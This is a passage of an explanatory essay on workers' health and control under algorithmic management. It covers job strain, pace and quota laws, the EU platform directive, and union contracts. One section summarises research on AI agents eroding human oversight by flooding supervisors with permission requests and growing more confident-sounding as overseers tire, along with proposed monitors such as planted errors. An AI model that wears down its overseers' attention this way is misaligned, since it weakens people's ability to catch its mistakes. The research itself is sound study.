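| Extra risk for people with job strain | Published studies | Unpublished data |
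|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 43% | 16% |
| Clinical depression | 77% | 27% |

Researchers are more likely to publish strong effects than weak ones, so the lower figures are probably closer to the truth. (The unpublished depression data also counted only people treated in hospital.) Kivimäki's team estimated that if job strain causes heart disease, eliminating it would prevent about 3.4% of cases, far fewer than eliminating smoking would.

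Karasek's more specific idea, that control makes high demands less harmful, has weaker support. Jan Häusser and colleagues reviewed a decade of studies in 2010 and found that demands and control were each associated with wellbeing, but they found much less evidence that one offsets the other. More control would therefore probably help a picker without making 400 picks an hour safe. It would rest the picker's tendons only if the picker could use it to slow down.

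Most of this research follows people in the jobs they already have, so its results may partly reflect unhealthy people ending up in worse jobs. Experiments are rarer. In one reported in 2016, Phyllis Moen, Erin Kelly and colleagues randomly assigned teams in the IT division of a large American company to a program that gave employees more say over when and where they worked. A year later, these employees reported less burnout and more job satisfaction than those on teams outside the program. The program also trained managers to be more supportive, so the improvement may not be due to greater control alone.

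### Who may adjust the machine's output

People value even a little control over an algorithm. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked volunteers to forecast students' test scores and offered them a statistical model. Volunteers were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and letting them adjust by two percentile points had about the same effect as letting them adjust by ten. An employer could therefore satisfy people with a control that changes almost nothing, so workers' satisfaction with a tool is poor evidence of how much power they have over it.

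In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) studied who holds that power in practice by interviewing 16 American workers, who also demonstrated the systems they used. The doctors could disregard their software, and one radiologist said that people still "make the final call". The bankers and loan officers had to accept an automated system's decision on each loan and explain refusals to customers, sometimes without understanding them. In a third group, software drew up schedules or made recommendations that everyone was expected to follow.

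Lee and her coauthors call the bankers' problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for decisions that the AI now makes. It resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the banker may have no chance to catch an error. The remedy depends on the job. A doctor needs help verifying a suggestion, a banker needs reasons and alternatives to offer the customer, and a worker scheduled by software needs a way to challenge its decisions over time. Lee and her coauthors didn't measure anyone's health, and 16 interviews can't show how common each arrangement is.

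Workers have more influence when they can change how the system is used, as well as its individual results. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) draws on two case studies of predictive maintenance, in which an AI forecasts when equipment will need repair. Specialists can interpret the forecasts together, adapt their procedures and refine the rules for improving the system. An employer who organizes work this way can use a less reliable AI instead of buying only highly reliable systems, because people compensate for its weaknesses and keep using their skills. Herrmann describes ten arrangements but doesn't recommend any one of them over the others, since the more ambitious ones take more effort to organize. He does insist that people shouldn't be left with only marginal tasks.

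None of this limits how much work there is. Employees at the technology company Ranganathan and Ye studied could choose their AI tools freely but still ended up sending them requests during lunch.

### Pace, volume and stopping the line

Some of the best evidence for limiting volume comes from nursing. In 2004 California began to enforce a maximum number of patients per hospital nurse. Paul Leigh and colleagues compared the change in injury rates there with the change in other states, and estimated in 2015 that the law had cut injuries and illnesses among registered nurses by about a third. Other changes in California may have contributed. The law capped each nurse's workload, so a hospital couldn't comply by telling nurses to hurry. The closest equivalent for checkers would be a limit on x-rays per radiologist or videos per moderator.

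Pace can matter even when the work is skilled. In the 1970s Marianne Frankenhaeuser and Bertil Gardell studied a Swedish sawmill where some men had to judge boards every few seconds as the machinery delivered them. They had higher adrenaline levels and more health complaints than colleagues with freer jobs in the same mill. The groups were small, but the sawmill job is a fairly close match for moderating videos at 15 seconds each.

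A worker who can stop the machine has some protection, though less than it seems. At NUMMI, a California car plant that General Motors ran jointly with Toyota, workers could pull a cord to halt the assembly line. Regulators still cited the plant for ergonomic hazards after it launched a new model in 1993. Paul Adler, Barbara Goldoftas and David Levine found that the next launch, two years later, went much better after the union and the regulators had put pressure on the company. A cord is useful when someone notices a fault, but a back strain develops over thousands of movements, so there is no particular moment to pull it. Workers who check a machine's output benefit from being able to stop it only if their quota is paused as well.

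### Breaks, rotation and practice

An AI agent may also ask for permission so often that the people supervising it stop reading the requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. They list countermeasures for the companies that build agents and the employers that use them. The tests of these measures come from other research, because the paper offers only the argument and the list.

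Rest breaks have been tested for longer than other improvements. Awwad Dababneh, Naomi Swanson and Richard Shell gave 30 workers in a meat-processing plant 36 extra minutes of rest a day, either as twelve 3-minute breaks or as four 9-minute ones. Output didn't fall under either schedule, and the longer breaks reduced discomfort in the legs. Traci Galinsky and colleagues found that extra 5-minute breaks reduced discomfort and eyestrain among data-entry workers without reducing their output. But a 2019 Cochrane review by Tessy Luger and colleagues found only low-quality evidence in six trials, and no clear effect on muscle and joint pain. Short breaks seem pleasant and unlikely to reduce output, but employers shouldn't count on them to prevent injuries.

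The evidence for rotating workers between tasks is weaker. In a year-long randomized trial at a Brazilian textile company, Maria Luiza Comper and colleagues found that rotation didn't reduce the hours lost to muscle and joint disorders. Rotation can only help if the tasks strain different parts of the body or mind. For example, moderators get relief from violent videos when they switch to spam, but not when they switch to another queue of violent videos.

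Mitchell and her coauthors also recommend switching between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in a flight simulator in 1996. Volunteers who briefly took over the engine gauges by hand midway through the session were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards, so practice can restore attention as well as skill.

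What people practice also matters. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the computer and recognizing instrument failures. A similar exercise for a radiologist would be to work out a diagnosis from an unmarked image, which takes longer than confirming one. Alternating between working with and without the machine may not be enough. The Polish endoscopists used AI in only some of their examinations, and their detection rate without it still fell, though AI may not have been the cause.

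Another measure is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this online along with two similar designs, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that showed it only on request. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI's suggestion simply came with an explanation. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. Participants also liked these designs less, so an employer who let staff choose the interface could end up with the one that makes them least careful.

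Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring whether checkers' reviews get faster or their disagreements get rarer. This could easily raise false alarms. The English breast screening experts sped up during a session without finding fewer cancers, yet such a system would have flagged them as tired. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge performance, which is a serious risk in workplaces that already time every scan.

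Planted errors, which the paper calls canaries, have been tried at airports and in laboratories, but two other ideas are new. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes smoother and more confident as its overseer tires. The paper recommends using several measures together but doesn't test any combination. It also recommends that employers remove output targets that discourage careful checking. This may well be the most important recommendation, and interface designers can't carry it out.

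### What quota laws do

California's AB 701, which took effect in January 2022, was the first American state law to regulate warehouse quotas directly. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*. These employers must give each worker a written description of any quota and the penalty for missing it. As the law firm Proskauer explains, they can't enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks or following safety laws. Workers can ask a court to stop an unlawful quota, and the state can use workers' compensation data to find warehouses with high injury rates, according to Safety+Health's *New California law expands protections for warehouse workers*.

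The law doesn't set a maximum pace. Suppose a warehouse demands 3,000 picks in a ten-hour shift that includes an hour of breaks. A worker who picks 300 an hour and takes every break reaches only 2,700, so the company can't punish the shortfall. But it could lower the quota to 2,700, which would still require 300 picks an hour. At that rate, the worker would go well past the limit on movements that Amazon's own researchers proposed.

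Enforcement has mostly concerned paperwork. In June 2024 the state announced $5.9 million in penalties against Amazon for not giving workers written quotas at two warehouses. It counted 59,017 violations at $100 each, or roughly $2,000 for each of the nearly 3,000 workers affected. Amazon argued that it had no fixed quotas because it compares workers with their peers, according to 404 Media. The labor commissioner rejected this, and Amazon appealed. If Amazon's description is accurate, its system may be harder on workers than a fixed quota, because they can't know in advance what pace they will have to match.

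Smaller cases had quicker results. According to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, the commissioner's office contacted more than 1,000 employers and let those breaking the law correct their practices. Kuang (2024) reported that the office made nearly 100 site visits, cited four other employers, and estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive quota notices as a result.

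New York's law took effect in June 2023 and works much the same way. Washington, Oregon and Minnesota have also passed quota laws. Minnesota's requires the state to investigate any warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. A second New York law, in force since June 2025, requires large warehouse employers to run programs to reduce ergonomic injuries. Both provisions address the injuries themselves, which a written notice can't prevent.

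The enforcement figures count notices, visits and fines, so they don't show whether fewer people got hurt. Amazon's national injury rate fell in 2025, but that figure includes states without quota laws, and the company was also changing some warehouses in other ways. A fair test would compare similar warehouses in states with and without a law, before and after it took effect. It would have to count injuries that put workers on light duty as well as those that keep them off work.

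### A human decision for platform workers

The European Union has gone further for the about 43 million people who work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. It also regulates the software that manages them.

Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a platform worker or close their account. The platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. It must reply to a request for review within two weeks, and correct or compensate for any decision that violated the worker's rights. It must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing the software it uses to manage workers, and large platforms must pay for an expert to advise those representatives.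 Platforms may not use the software in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted rides they thought were unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

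But requiring a human decision also creates a job for a checker. If software proposes 500 suspensions a day and one employee has to confirm them all, that employee has 58 seconds for each, and a driver may be no better off than before. The directive partly addresses this by requiring platforms to employ enough people to oversee the software and to give them the training and authority to override it. Platforms can't dismiss or discipline an overseer for doing so. The AI Act also requires overseers to have competence and authority, but the directive's ban on dismissal and discipline goes further, because it removes one of the main reasons a checker has for approving everything. Neither law sets a maximum caseload.

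Only four member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Unions also warned that some governments planned to weaken existing protections, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

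Workers have some protection even while the directive is delayed. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for automating decisions to suspend drivers. Subcontracting may be harder to deal with. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports requiring German food delivery platforms to employ their riders directly, because a platform that uses subcontractors can direct the work without being the employer. Amazon's delivery drivers are in a similar position.

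### What unions have negotiated

Union contracts can be more specific than laws, because the people who write them know the job. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won an agreement that barred studios from requiring writers to use AI. Studios also had to tell writers when they gave them AI-generated material, and to pay writers who reworked an AI's script the rate for a new script, not the lower rate for a rewrite. Translators who do post-editing have no such protection.

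The Teamsters' 2023 contract with the delivery company UPS bars the company from filming drivers with cameras inside the cab. UPS generally can't fire a driver based solely on tracking data unless the driver was dishonest. Drivers who want shorter days can put themselves on a list, and UPS must pay them a penalty if it keeps them working more than 9.5 hours on three days in a week. The penalty gives the company a financial reason to load fewer parcels.

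A say in how AI is introduced does little to help workers if their employer can ignore it. Politico's contract with its journalists required 60 days' notice before the company introduced AI that would significantly affect their jobs. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the agreement with two AI products, one of which published live summaries of political events. The union could enforce its rights, but only after the products had launched.

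These contracts show what workers can obtain, but nobody has measured whether they have made UPS drivers or screenwriters healthier. In 2007, Matt Egan and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of efforts to give employees more say and found that health, especially mental health, often improved when employees gained control. None of the studies was a randomized trial, and health got worse in two where the employer was also cutting jobs. Consulting workers may not help much if they suspect they are planning their own replacement.

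Most workers have no contract of this kind. In June 2026 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken federal law by refusing to recognize a union, according to *Amazon ordered to bargain with Teamsters in case that could set back* (Dent, 2026). Even with an order to bargain, the union would still have to negotiate any limit on picks per hour.

### Power or design?

Doctorow has argued since 2021 that the trouble with reverse centaurs is power, not automation itself. In his view, bargaining power determines whether a worker gets the second-opinion tool or the quota. Engineers and work psychologists more often treat bad jobs as design failures. Herrmann writes of optimizing technology, skills and organization together, which assumes that employers and workers can both gain if someone plans the job properly.

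Amazon's record supports Doctorow's view. Job rotation reduced injuries in the company's own tests, but half the sites suspended it for Prime Day, and the workers it protected couldn't keep it in place. Accuracy targets likewise discourage content moderators from using tools that gray out disturbing images. At Kowalski's retailer, which introduced robots without raising quotas, the work was no more physically demanding than pulling carts. In all three cases, the effect on workers depended on who decided how much work to demand.

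Other evidence supports the view that design matters independently of workers' bargaining power. Kowalski also found that pickers' alienation depended on the type of robot, even without higher quotas. Sweden's screening trial found more cancers with far fewer readings because its designers thought about who should see which images and when, and this required no change in anyone's bargaining power. A strong union can't overcome the prevalence effect, even if it wins radiologists more time for each x-ray.

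Doctorow is more persuasive about injuries and exhaustion than about missed errors. The measures most likely to protect a picker reduce output, so an employer has a reason to refuse them until a union or regulator insists. Better checking, however, can pay for itself, at least where the employer bears the cost of mistakes. At NUMMI, engineers had to redesign the jobs, but they did it properly only after the union and regulators intervened.
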